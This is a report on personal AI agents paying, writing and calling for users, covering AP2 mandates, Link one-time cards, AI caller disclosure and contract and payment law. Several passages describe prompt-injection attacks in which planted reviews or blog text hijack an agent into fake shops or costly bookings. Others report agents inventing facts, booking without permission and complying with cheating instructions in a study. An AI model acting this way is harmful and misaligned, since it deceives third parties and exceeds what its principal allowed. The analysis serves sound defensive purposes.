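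There seems to be no report of Meta doing any of this, and a company that wants people to trust an agent with their mail has good reason not to. But users could hardly tell if it did. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent didn't notice their worse prices even with the alternatives in front of them, and a slight preference for certain shops would be harder to spot. Outside researchers could test for it by giving many agents the same shopping task and comparing where they buy. Providers could also make it a rule to show any commission before the principal approves a purchase.

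A flat subscription fee removes the provider's motive to steer purchases but gives it a motive to save money by using a cheaper model. The principal may not notice the worse bargains that result. Privacy International also worries that AI companies, as they expand their business models, will start making money from the personal data their agents collect.

Meta's position is unusual because it also owns Facebook Marketplace, where Matt Robb's agent agreed to sell his keyboard. If the buyer had also used Muse, Meta's systems would have held both the highest price he would pay and the lowest Robb would accept. Meta says each user's virtual machine is private, which should keep the two figures separate, but neither man could have checked this.

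## How an agent pays

Once Nora's agent has found something at a good price, it has to pay for it. The shop and the bank must then accept a payment from software that may not be doing what Nora wants.

### What a card payment proves

When Nora buys something online herself, she types in her card number, its expiry date and the security code. These prove only that whoever typed them knew the card details. If her bank has doubts, it can use a system called 3-D Secure to ask her to confirm the payment in her banking app or with a code. Her confirmation is better evidence that she is the one paying, because only she should be able to give it.

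Google started AP2, a set of rules for payments by agents. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is "directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website". This assumption fails with an agent, which can enter the same details from the same browser whether the user asked for the item, the model misunderstood the request, or a web page hijacked the agent. The payment looks the same to the shop in each case, so it no longer shows that the user approved the purchase.

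### A stored card

The least restricted way for an agent to pay is with a card already on file. Many shops save their customers' cards, so an agent in a browser where Nora is signed in can press the order button. It never sees the card number, but it can order anything the shop sells, up to her credit limit. Giving the agent the number is riskier, because the number works at other shops too and planted text could trick the agent into entering it at a fraudulent one.

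Only Nora's bank and the provider's own checks, such as Muse's approval requests, limit what the agent can spend on a stored card. Nora could set her own limit by giving the agent a prepaid card with a small balance.

### One-time card numbers

Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Link can issue a card number for a single purchase. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, sets out the steps:

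1. The agent sends Link a spend request, with the amount, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters of what it is buying and why.
2. Nora has 30 minutes to approve or refuse the request.
3. If she approves it, Link issues a card number, which the agent enters in the shop's payment form. The shop never receives her real card number.
4. After one successful payment, the number stops working.

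If shipping or tax pushes the total above the approved amount, the agent has to ask for approval again. In one of Stripe's examples, running shoes cost $120 and shipping adds $11, so the customer sees a request for $131. Her bank can still require a 3-D Secure challenge, and the purchase resumes once she completes it.

Muse can use Nora's saved payment method instead of a one-time card at the more than 1 million businesses that accept Link directly. Stripe says that in either case, users approve the total of every purchase in the chat, and Muse never sees their payment details. For agents in general, Link also lets people approve a budget and leave the individual purchases to the agent, which amounts to a standing permission to spend.

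Nora's approval is only as reliable as the information she sees. For a one-time card, the agent supplies the seller's name, web address and description. If the agent has mistaken a fake shop for a real one, the request will present the shop as real, and the amount will look right. Link's own payment tokens are safer in this respect because Link, rather than the agent, identifies the seller.

### Tokens for one agent and one merchant

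Visa and Mastercard can build limits into the card network. Phone wallets already pay with a token, a substitute number that the network translates back into the real card number. With an agent token, the network can also tie the number to one registered agent and one merchant, and refuse the payment if anyone else presents the token or the agent uses it at another merchant.

Unlike a one-time card, such a token can pay for groceries from the same shop every week. It can also show the bank that an agent is paying. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to use tokenised versions of the consumer's chosen card, which would preserve rewards and other preferences. The token limits who may pay whom, but it doesn't record what Nora wanted to buy.

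The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025, uses a similar credential that works for one seller up to a set amount. The protocol's main purpose is to give agents a standard way to send orders to a shop's checkout without clicking through its pages. The original version relied on the provider's app to get the buyer's approval and didn't require a record signed by the buyer.

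### One pair of shoes under AP2

AP2 does require such a record, called a mandate. The shop verifies a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies handling the payment verify a payment mandate covering the money. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, says it is building on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a framework Mastercard developed with Google.

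Each mandate carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone can check the signature, and it stops matching if somebody alters the record. Suppose Nora asks her agent for "running shoes, size 42, under $120, before Friday" and goes into a meeting. Under the current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it understood and drafts two open mandates, which set limits without fixing the purchase. A screen that runs no language model, called a trusted surface, shows them to Nora. She confirms with her fingerprint, and it signs them with her key.
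2. While she is away, the agent finds a pair for $104 plus $8 shipping. The shop sends it a signed checkout with the item and the total.
3. The agent writes two closed mandates for exactly this purchase and signs them with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without it.
4. The company that holds Nora's card details, such as her digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a token for this purchase.
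5. The shop checks the checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The processor and the shop each sign a receipt.

| Record | What it contains | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | One pair, from a list of product numbers in size 42, at either of two shops | Nora, through the trusted surface | The shop |
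| Open payment mandate | At most $119.99, to either shop, paid by Thursday night | Nora, through the trusted surface | Her wallet, the card network if it takes part, and the payment processor |
| Checkout | Blue pair, size 42, $112 with shipping | The shop | The shop, when the agent sends back its approval |
| Closed checkout mandate | Approval of that checkout | The agent | The shop |
| Closed payment mandate | $112 to that shop from Nora's card | The agent | Her wallet, the card network if it takes part, and the payment processor |
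| Payment receipt | Whether the payment succeeded | The payment processor | Whoever settles a dispute |
| Checkout receipt | The order number, or the reason for a refusal | The shop | Whoever settles a dispute |

AP2 also has a simpler arrangement in which the agent's provider signs the open mandates with its own key after Nora consents. The shop then has to trust the provider. If Nora is present for the purchase, she can skip the open mandates and approve the shop's final checkout herself.

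These records don't capture all of Nora's request. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two standard limits on the goods, a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable products. It has no field for a shoe size, so the agent has to turn "size 42" into product numbers before she signs. The mandate doesn't cover a better pair that turns up later at a third shop. The advantage is that the shop's software can check the order by comparing numbers, without any judgement. An order for two pairs, or one that added socks, would fail.

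The price limit applies to the whole payment, so a $115 pair with $11 shipping would exceed it, even if Nora had been thinking only of the label price. AP2's *Payment Mandate* captures "before Friday" less accurately, because its date limit governs when the payment happens, not when the shoes arrive. A payment late on Thursday would satisfy it even if delivery took two weeks. Developers can define further limits, such as a delivery date, but the companies that check these limits would have to support them.

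The rules are still a draft, and they are inconsistent about the price limit. The definition calls for a whole number of cents, but the example beside it gives the maximum as 100.50. Two companies that read this differently would disagree about Nora's limit by a factor of 100.

### The evidence in a dispute

Suppose Nora complains that she never ordered blue shoes. The shop can produce the checkout mandates, and her wallet or the processor can produce the payment mandates. Both contain the same hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed checkout, which proves they belong to the same purchase. The shop can't later change the item or the price, because its signature covers them. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026), which adds AP2 to a standard for online checkouts, requires the shop's signature for this reason.

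Together the records show which limits Nora signed, what the shop offered and what the agent accepted. If the agent had used a stored card instead, the bank would have little more than the amount, the date and the shop's name.

But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the records or how a bank would get the shop's half of them. To protect Nora's privacy, the payment mandate doesn't list what she bought, so her bank would need the checkout mandate from the shop or her agent. Neither mandate has to include her original sentence, so if she and the provider disagree about what she asked for, they will have to check the chat.

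### What a signature cannot settle

Nora's request for "running shoes" was vague. It could mean road or trail shoes, and if the agent lists trail shoes, she may sign without noticing. AP2 allows a shop to ask the buyer to come back when a request isn't for a specific product, but a shop that wants the sale has little reason to do so.

An agent can also obey every limit and still buy the wrong thing. A bright orange pair of shoes at $119 passes all the checks, even if the same pair costs $80 elsewhere. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error* gives the example of a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. Software can enforce the price limit, but it can't use a list of product numbers to make sure the room is quiet.

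The hardest case is prompt injection, in which planted text misleads the agent. AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent it, and tells designers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. If the attack comes after Nora has signed, her limits still hold, so a hijacked agent could choose the worst pair on the list but couldn't send $500 to a stranger.

The agent might still buy two pairs, one from each shop. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but it relies mainly on the agent's own software to follow this rule. The wallet and the processor are allowed to refuse a second purchase, but they don't have to.

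A malicious review could lead the agent to put a fake shop on the list before Nora signs the mandate, and her signature would then be evidence that she had approved the shop. In the standard check, the shop's software compares only the product numbers, but Nora reads product names drafted by the agent. Unless the trusted surface looks up the numbers itself, a hijacked agent could list a phone case as "running shoes, size 42", and the order would go through. The shop's signed checkout would show the mismatch afterwards.

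### Getting the money back

A buyer with the wrong shoes mostly wants a refund, whoever was at fault. Muse is the first agent covered by Link's purchase protections, according to Meta. They cost the user nothing, and Link's *What’s covered with protections?* lists the most that each will pay per claim:

- $500 for damage, loss or theft
- $500 for price protection, if the price drops after the purchase
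- $250 for no-fee returns
- $1,000 under a refund guarantee, which Link adds for purchases made through Muse

The first three last 90 days from purchase or delivery, whichever comes first, as Link's *When does my protection start and end?* explains.

None of these headings mentions a mistake by the agent. The refund guarantee presumably works like the return guarantees on some credit cards, which pay when a shop won't take an item back. In that case, it would help Nora if Muse bought shoes in the wrong size from a shop that refuses returns. It wouldn't help if the shoes came late, because Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* excludes promised delivery times. It also excludes used goods, perishables and tickets of any kind. Concert tickets are one of AP2's examples of what an agent might buy while its principal is away.

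Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) narrows the offer further. Only US residents qualify, and a purchase's eligibility depends on the merchant and the item. Nora would learn whether hers was eligible from an email after paying. Outside insurers pay the claims, and Stripe owes her nothing if they refuse. This is useful cover for ordinary shopping mishaps, but not a good reason to give an agent more freedom.

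American Express' *The next generation of commerce* says that the company will "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. Tearsheet says the protection is meant for purchases that the customer authorised but didn't intend, like the noisy hotel room. This would fill a gap that mandates leave open, but American Express will need some way to tell an agent's error from a customer's change of mind.

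### What people use in late 2026

Agents already use one-time cards and Link payments. Besides Muse, Link's wallet serves Instinct and Grok Bot. Stripe counts more than 300 million Link users, but that includes everyone with a Link account. The company doesn't appear to have published how many purchases agents make. The agent wallet is open only to customers in the United States and Canada, though they can buy from sellers elsewhere.

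*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October 2026 and expected to double that number within months. But Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that the business "remains very small". Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents.

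The best published estimate, from research that Mastercard cited in July, is that "agent-mediated" purchases made up 0.4% of online purchases worldwide by number and 0.2% by value. This would make the average agent-mediated purchase about half the size of the average online purchase. A person may have completed the payment in some of these purchases, so the share that agents pay for alone may be lower.

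AP2 has a specification and sample code, but there seem to be no published figures for purchases made with it. The version that lets agents pay while the principal is away dates only from 2026. For now, someone who shops through Muse has no signed list of acceptable shoes to rely on and has to read each approval request before tapping "allow".

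## Writing and calling in another person's name

A payment mandate shows a shop that an agent placed the order. Nothing in Nora's email to the dental practice showed that it came from an agent, so the receptionist answered it as a message from a patient.

### How an agent passes for its principal

Everything the agent sends from Nora's account carries her name, and the agent usually writes in the first person, as people do from their own accounts, with sentences such as "I'm afraid I can't make Thursday". A human assistant would more likely write "Nora can't make Thursday", so the receptionist would know that somebody else was writing.

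A model can copy Nora's style without special training. The agent's software can add a few messages from her sent folder to the model's input, and the model will write in the same style, with her usual greeting and an initial as the sign-off. The receptionist has probably never noticed how Nora writes, but Nora's sister has, and without the imitation she might have realised that Nora hadn't written the message.

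The agent may also invent small facts to keep a conversation going. The real reason is a meeting at work, but if the receptionist replies, "Oh dear, nothing serious?", the agent can mention a cold or a sick child, as people often do, without any record that Nora has either. Muse invented a fact in this way when it told the buyer outside Matt Robb's building, "Yep I'm here!"

Inventing a fact and exceeding permission are separate faults, and an agent can commit either one alone. If Nora lets her agent move the check-up and it falsely says she has the flu, it has made only the change she allowed but has told the practice something untrue. If it gives the true reason but accepts a day she had ruled out, it has exceeded her permission without misleading anyone. Nora can fix the second problem by agreeing to the new day, but her later approval can't make the flu excuse true.

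The two faults also need different checks. A permission system can establish that the agent may write to the practice, but not that what it writes is true. Asking Nora to approve each message may not help either, because she might be glad of a convenient excuse. A provider could have a second model look for claims about the principal's health, family or whereabouts that neither the principal nor the agent's records support, though it would miss some. Often the agent could leave out the reason, since most practices will move an appointment without one. If it invents a case of flu instead, the receptionist may ask Nora on Wednesday whether she has recovered, and Nora may not know why.

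### From a secretary to a cloned voice

People have long let others write for them. How much this misleads the reader depends on what the reader assumes. Suppose Nora needs a tooth out, and the receptionist emails to ask whether she has stopped taking her blood thinners, as her doctor told her to. The receptionist receives the reply "Yes, on Monday."

If Nora's secretary sends that answer and signs as her secretary, the receptionist knows the answer is second-hand. She can ask the secretary to check, or ring Nora herself.

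When a letter is ghostwritten, the secretary writes the answer in Nora's name and Nora reads it before it is sent. The receptionist wrongly assumes Nora chose the words, but Nora has seen the question and stands behind the answer, which is what matters for the operation. The reader loses more from ghostwriting when the effort is part of the message, as in a letter of condolence.

If an agent answers the receptionist as Nora without showing Nora the message, the receptionist believes that her patient has confirmed the answer, when Nora hasn't seen the question. The answer may be correct, if the agent found it in a note Nora made on Monday, but the receptionist now has no reason to double-check it.

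People may be quite willing to let an AI act for them without disclosing it. In a 2025 experiment, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed an average of 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other side couldn't tell, and they expected others to do the same. The people on the other side did no worse than those who knew they were dealing with a human. That is mildly reassuring, although the experiment didn't involve matters such as medical treatment.

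A voice cloned by software from recordings of a person adds false proof of identity, because people recognise callers they know by voice and rarely ask for anything further. This would matter more to Nora's mother than to the receptionist, since her mother would believe she had spoken to her daughter and might act on what she heard in the caller's tone. Once she found out, she would also have reason to doubt the next call, even if Nora made it herself.

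A caller can mislead people about whether they are talking to Nora and about whether they are talking to a human. On the phone, a synthetic voice can do the second without the first, because it can sound human without sounding like anyone in particular.

### Google Duplex and its hesitations

Google demonstrated such a voice at its developer conference in May 2018, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings. In one, Duplex called a hair salon and said it was booking for a client, so it was not posing as the customer. But it hesitated and said "mm-hmm" like a person and never mentioned that it was a machine, and the woman who answered gave no sign of noticing.

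The audience in the hall laughed and applauded, but critics such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected that Google had added the hesitations to deceive the person who picked up. Google's engineers had said that an "um" covers the pause while the system prepares its reply and makes the conversation more comfortable. Both accounts can be right, because an "um" that fills a delay also suggests that a person is speaking, and the woman at the salon had no reason to think otherwise.

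Within days Google promised that the system would identify itself. When reporters tried it that June, the voice introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, though it still said "um".

That seems a reasonable compromise, because once a caller has said that it is a machine, its hesitations can't do much to hide the fact, and they still help the two sides take turns. *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), a start-up's launch announcement, makes the case for hesitations again. CALL-E places calls for other companies' agents after the user has approved the plan for each call. Teng Ren, who runs the company behind it, describes an agent ringing a restaurant to move a booking. The host says "mm-hmm" to agree, and the agent stops as if she had asked a question. When she says "Tuesday at… let me check", it cuts in to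 accept Tuesday before she has given a time.

Ren is right that timing matters, because an agent that makes those mistakes will get bookings wrong. But in his story, the host hangs up because she realizes from the odd timing that she is talking to an AI. Better timing would stop her from hanging up for that reason only if nobody had already told her.

Duplex returned in November 2026 as part of Tasks in Gemini, Google's assistant for errands. Google used to train a separate dialogue model for each kind of call, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026). The new version runs on Google's general Gemini 4 models and can phone a business about almost anything a user describes when the business has no suitable website or form.

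### Who calls whom in late 2026

Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) recounts Google's own example, in which Josh Woodward, a vice president at the company, asked Gemini to book a car service at either of the two nearest dealerships. Gemini called both at once, waited on hold and put an appointment in his calendar in under five minutes. It told the dealership straight away that it was an AI. Rijo's *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026) reports that the calls are available in all but five US states.

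Muse's calling feature left limited testing in November. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, compares it with rival features. Instinct calls businesses from its own phone. Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, adds that the company hasn't said whether it operates in Europe, where AI callers must now identify themselves.

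Grok Bot, the personal agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX, has the most explicit rules. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, publishes them on its website as the *Grok Bot Terms*.

| Caller | Whom it may call | What it says about itself | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Tasks) | Businesses, which can opt out | That it is an AI, at the start | Users in 45 US states |
| Muse | US businesses | No published wording | Paying subscribers in the US |
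| Instinct | Businesses | No published wording | Users of its Concierge service |
| Grok Bot | US businesses, and individuals who have agreed to hear from the user | That it is a virtual assistant calling on the user's behalf | Verified US users with a paid X subscription |

Neither Meta nor Instinct appears to have published what its caller says first, so it is unclear whether their callers introduce themselves as AI. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) mentions that some businesses hang up on Muse when they realise it is an AI, but they could have learned that from an introduction or from the voice. None of the four is reported to imitate its user's voice.

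Grok Bot's users can't change or switch off its introduction. SpaceX's terms forbid impersonation and require users to get consent from anyone they call. Getting consent from other users is easier, because everyone who accepts the terms agrees to receive calls from other people's Grok Bots in an AI-generated voice. If Nora's sister uses Grok Bot, she has agreed to calls from Nora's bot, though she may not remember doing so.

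The caller ID can also conflict with what the caller says. Grok used to call from temporary numbers, but by 4 December it could call from the user's own verified number, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*. Google's Call for Me, a similar feature for some Pixel phones in the United States, also uses the owner's number. This helps the practice see which patient the call concerns and ring her back. But anyone who has saved Nora's number will see her name before the agent speaks, and if they talk over its introduction, they may continue to think she is on the line.

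The problem will matter more if agents start to call users' friends and family, which Keverenge notes Google is exploring. Friends and family want to talk to the user, whereas a receptionist mainly needs to know which patient wants which day.

### The Muse callers who were people

In September 2026 Meta tested having people make some of its Muse AI agent's phone calls. According to an internal post to employees quoted in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026), Muse could now hand a request to "a trained human agent, who places the call". That same week Meta's executives were publicly promoting Muse's phone calls.

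TechSpot, citing Reuters, says Meta switched the feature on for half its employees and let them opt out. At least one tester learned only after a call that a person had made it, and worried about the information they had shared thinking only software would handle it. Meta told staff that the contractors had received a lot of training to keep data safe. One employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. Another, who had asked Muse to negotiate his cable bill, found from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call. Meta apologised to him and said the contractor would not work on its projects again.

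Disclosure usually concerns the person who answers the phone, who may mistake a machine for a human. Here, the business that took the call was talking to a human, as it probably assumed, but the principal wrongly believed that a machine was handling the call. If the contractor said "I'm calling for Nora", the receptionist was in the same position as someone dealing with a secretary who signs as secretary. Nora, however, might have told a stranger about a medical problem that she had meant to share only with a computer. If the contractor had read out a standard introduction saying that the caller was an AI, both Nora and the receptionist would have been misled. Neither Koebler nor TechSpot reports what the contractors said about themselves.

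Meta had a practical reason to use human callers, since in its internal tests calls made by people succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, and calls made entirely by AI succeeded much less often. A Meta executive conceded that introducing human callers without clear disclosure had been a mistake, and the company withdrew the feature for the time being. A spokesperson said Meta would release it only with appropriate disclosures and safeguards. All the known cases come from the internal test, so there is no evidence that Meta's contractors made calls for ordinary Muse users.

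### Whether people cheat more through a machine

The agents so far misled people without being told to, but a principal can also want an agent to mislead. On 3 November Peter Yang, who makes videos about technology, posted one of Grok Bot negotiating his internet bill with Comcast. Hembree (2026) recounts in *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* that the bot talked for about 25 minutes, turned down three attempts to sell him extra services and cited a competitor's offer to get a lower price. It asked Yang before accepting. Yang says he will save nearly $500 a year. Nothing suggests that the bot made up the competitor's offer, but someone who tells an agent only to get the bill down lets the agent decide whether to make one up.

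Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people take advantage of that sort of vagueness. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls totalled 35, so honest reporting paid 35 cents, and reporting a six every time paid 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program to report for them. In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies had similar results. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language.

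| How people reported or gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 3, report 3" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |
| Wrote instructions in ordinary language | About 75% |

Turning a dial towards profit gets a similar result to writing "if 3, report 6", but the person doesn't have to spell out the false report. Köbis and colleagues think this is why honesty fell so far, and the pattern fits. The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, though. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so the researchers classed anyone who chose the middle out of uncertainty as a partial cheat.

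People give personal agents instructions in ordinary language, so the last row is closest to Nora's situation. About a quarter of those participants asked for some cheating, and they asked human agents for it about as often as they asked machines. However, their task had an obvious right answer. The instruction "Get my bill down" is also in ordinary language, but it works more like the dial.

The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Köbis and colleagues passed the instructions to 975 people and four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). When told to cheat fully, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a task in which participants declared income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models complied around 60% of the time. Across the two tasks, human agents carried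 out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money.

About 15 in 100 people in the die-roll study asked their agent to cheat fully. At the reported compliance rates, human agents would carry out four to six of those 15 requests, and the models about 14. More dishonest requests would therefore succeed with the models, even if using them made nobody less honest.

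The models are now obsolete, so their compliance rates are weak evidence of how Muse or Grok Bot would behave. The results for people should hold up better, because the first two studies used no language model. A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong did little to stop most of the models from cheating. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's own instructions, worked best. Today's providers can write that ban for a die-roll task, but they can't list in advance every false excuse that might get Nora out of a cancellation fee.

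## Who is bound and who bears the loss

A false excuse might embarrass Nora, but a promise or purchase made from her account can cost her money. The business will expect her to honour it whether or not she knew about it, and contract law determines whether she has to. If she does, she may still be able to recover the money from her bank, her card company or the provider.

Small losses of this kind already happen. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, repeats a Forbes report about Jason Yeh, an investor who wanted Instinct only to look for restaurants with a free table that evening or another. The agent went ahead and booked one, and Yeh ended up with a cancellation fee of $200 that he hadn't agreed to.

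### Authority

In law, authority is the power to bind another person by acting for them. Suppose Nora employs a human assistant, Ben, and tells him to book a hotel room for under $300. Ben has actual authority to book such a room because Nora gave him permission, but that authority doesn't extend to spending $900.

Ben may still have apparent authority, which arises when something Nora said or did gives the hotel good reason to believe that he can make this kind of booking for her. If she has told the hotel that Ben handles her travel, and has paid for expensive bookings he made before, a $900 booking will probably bind her despite the limit she set in private. If the hotel has only Ben's word for it, the booking generally doesn't bind her, and the hotel can claim its loss from Ben.

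A legal agent is a person or organisation that has agreed to act for somebody else. A program can't agree to anything, and the hotel can't sue it, so a personal AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

Even as an instrument, software can bind its user, and Nora may be worse off with it than with Ben. The hotel knows it is dealing with someone else when Ben calls and can ask what Nora has allowed, but it sees only a booking from Nora when her agent uses her account. A court might apply apparent authority by analogy, but Nora would usually still be bound, because she gave the software her name, account and card.

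### Rules for contracts made by software

The main US statute on the subject, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, dates from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14, a program can form a contract with another program or with a person, even if nobody reviewed what the programs did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the decision to program and use the machine.

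Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, including an act done through a program. The commentary's example is a computer that orders goods when stock runs low, within limits its owner has programmed. The example doesn't cover a program that exceeds its owner's limits.

Section 10 protects people who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine, so it doesn't help Nora here. If she had typed "11 rooms" instead of "1" on a hotel's automated website, and the site had given her no chance to correct it, she could cancel, provided she told the hotel promptly, gave back anything she had received and hadn't benefited from the booking. The hotel's terms couldn't remove this right.

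The rule doesn't protect Nora when her own agent makes the mistake. The commentary calls that a system error and leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake, unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. Section 10 can even work against her. If the owner of a guest house emails her agent a price of $30 instead of $300 and the agent accepts immediately, the owner may be able to cancel the booking.

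The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a newer set of rules that the United Nations' trade law commission wrote for countries to copy into their own law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected. Under article 8, which countries can leave out, the other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

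The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has model rules for "digital assistants" that are more generous to consumers, though they aren't law either. Its members adopted them in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer*, 2025). *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises Article 22, which limits when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's if they depart from what the consumer could reasonably expect. As summarised, this protection doesn't seem to depend on what the business knew, so more of the risk would fall on the business. At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns about whether that is fair to traders.

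### A $900 room

Suppose Nora tells her agent to book one night in a hotel for under $300. While she is in a meeting, the agent books a non-refundable $900 room on the hotel's website and pays with a saved card.

The hotel advertised a room at $900 and received an acceptance from a customer's account. It had no reason to know about the $300 limit, so under US law it probably has a binding contract. UNCITRAL's article 8 wouldn't change that, because the hotel doesn't meet the second condition. The hotel's position would be weaker if the agent had written "my budget is $300" in the booking form, or if the payment had come with a signed mandate showing the limit.

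Nora's best argument is mistake. US courts sometimes release a party who alone was mistaken about something basic, but only if that party didn't bear the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A court could easily find that Nora took the risk when she let software buy things unsupervised, and enforcing a $900 hotel booking would hardly be unconscionable. She should object as soon as she finds out, because staying in the room would look like approval. She may lose the full $900 if she doesn't use the room, but using it means spending at least $600 more than she wanted to.

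Her case also depends on what she wrote. If she had wanted three nights and asked for "under $300" without adding "in total", the agent could have booked three nights at $299 each, for a total of $897. It would be hard to say that the agent had disobeyed her.

The provider isn't a party to the hotel contract, so the hotel has no obvious claim against it. Nora could argue that the provider broke its contract with her or supplied a defective service. She would have a decent argument, since an ordinary program can compare a price with a limit. But participants at a symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association, the US retail banks' trade group, doubted that many consumers would bring such claims, according to its report *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). Legal costs can exceed a small loss, and most online services' terms require arbitration and restrict class actions. US courts are also often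 reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence or product liability cases.

### If somebody hijacked the agent

Now suppose the agent chose the $900 room because it read an instruction planted on a travel blog by someone who earns a commission on bookings at that hotel. The hotel didn't know about the instruction.

This improves Nora's position with the hotel only slightly. The commentary to the US act recognises that a person may disown a message because of fraud or a hacker. But in this case somebody misled software Nora had chosen to use, without forging her signature or breaking into her account. According to UNCITRAL's guide, article 8 covers interference by third parties, but it protects Nora only if the hotel had reason to know that she didn't expect the booking. When both sides are innocent, therefore, the loss tends to stay with the person who used the agent.

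If the hotel had planted the instruction on its own website, it couldn't rely on the booking, and Nora could accuse it of fraud. The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply.

| Does the booking bind Nora? | The agent made a mistake | A stranger planted the instruction | The hotel planted the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law | Probably | Probably, though she can argue fraud | No |
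| UNCITRAL's model law, with article 8 | Yes, unless national law on mistake frees her | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| European Law Institute's model rules | Probably not | Probably not | No |

A hijacking doesn't excuse the provider either. Meta, for example, has acknowledged that attacks through the data an agent reads will sometimes happen, so it could hardly call one unforeseeable. Even if nobody can prevent every attack, a separate program that enforced the $300 limit would have stopped this booking, however thoroughly the attacker had misled the model.

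### What a bank has to refund

Nora may also be able to recover money under US payment law. Regulation E applies if she paid from a bank account, for instance with a debit card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator that interprets the rule, considers a transfer unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit (*Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, 2021).

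The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly they report it. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a customer who knows on Monday that someone has stolen their card but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The customer bears $50 of the first amount and $450 of the second, a total of $500. If the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer would bear only $150, because their liability for losses in the first two business days is limited to $50.

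| How the customer paid | When the customer reports it | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| US bank account, with a lost or stolen card or code | Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
| The same | Later, but within 60 days of the statement | $500 |
| The same | More than 60 days after the statement | The amounts above, plus everything taken after day 60 and before the report |
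| US bank account, without a card or code | Within 60 days of the statement | Nothing |
| US credit card | At any time | $50 for use before the report |

Carelessness doesn't raise the limits on a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers from a bank account. The limits apply even if the customer wrote the PIN on the card. If the bank claims that the customer authorised the transfer, the bank has to prove it.

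People who use agents could still miss the 60-day deadline. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents, which took a median of 70 days to come to light. With monthly statements, the deadline falls roughly 60 to 90 days after a payment, so some customers who discovered a payment after 70 days would be too late. The record doesn't appear to be limited to payments, though, and a strange charge on a statement is easier to notice than a leaked email.

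### Whether a shared login counts as furnished access

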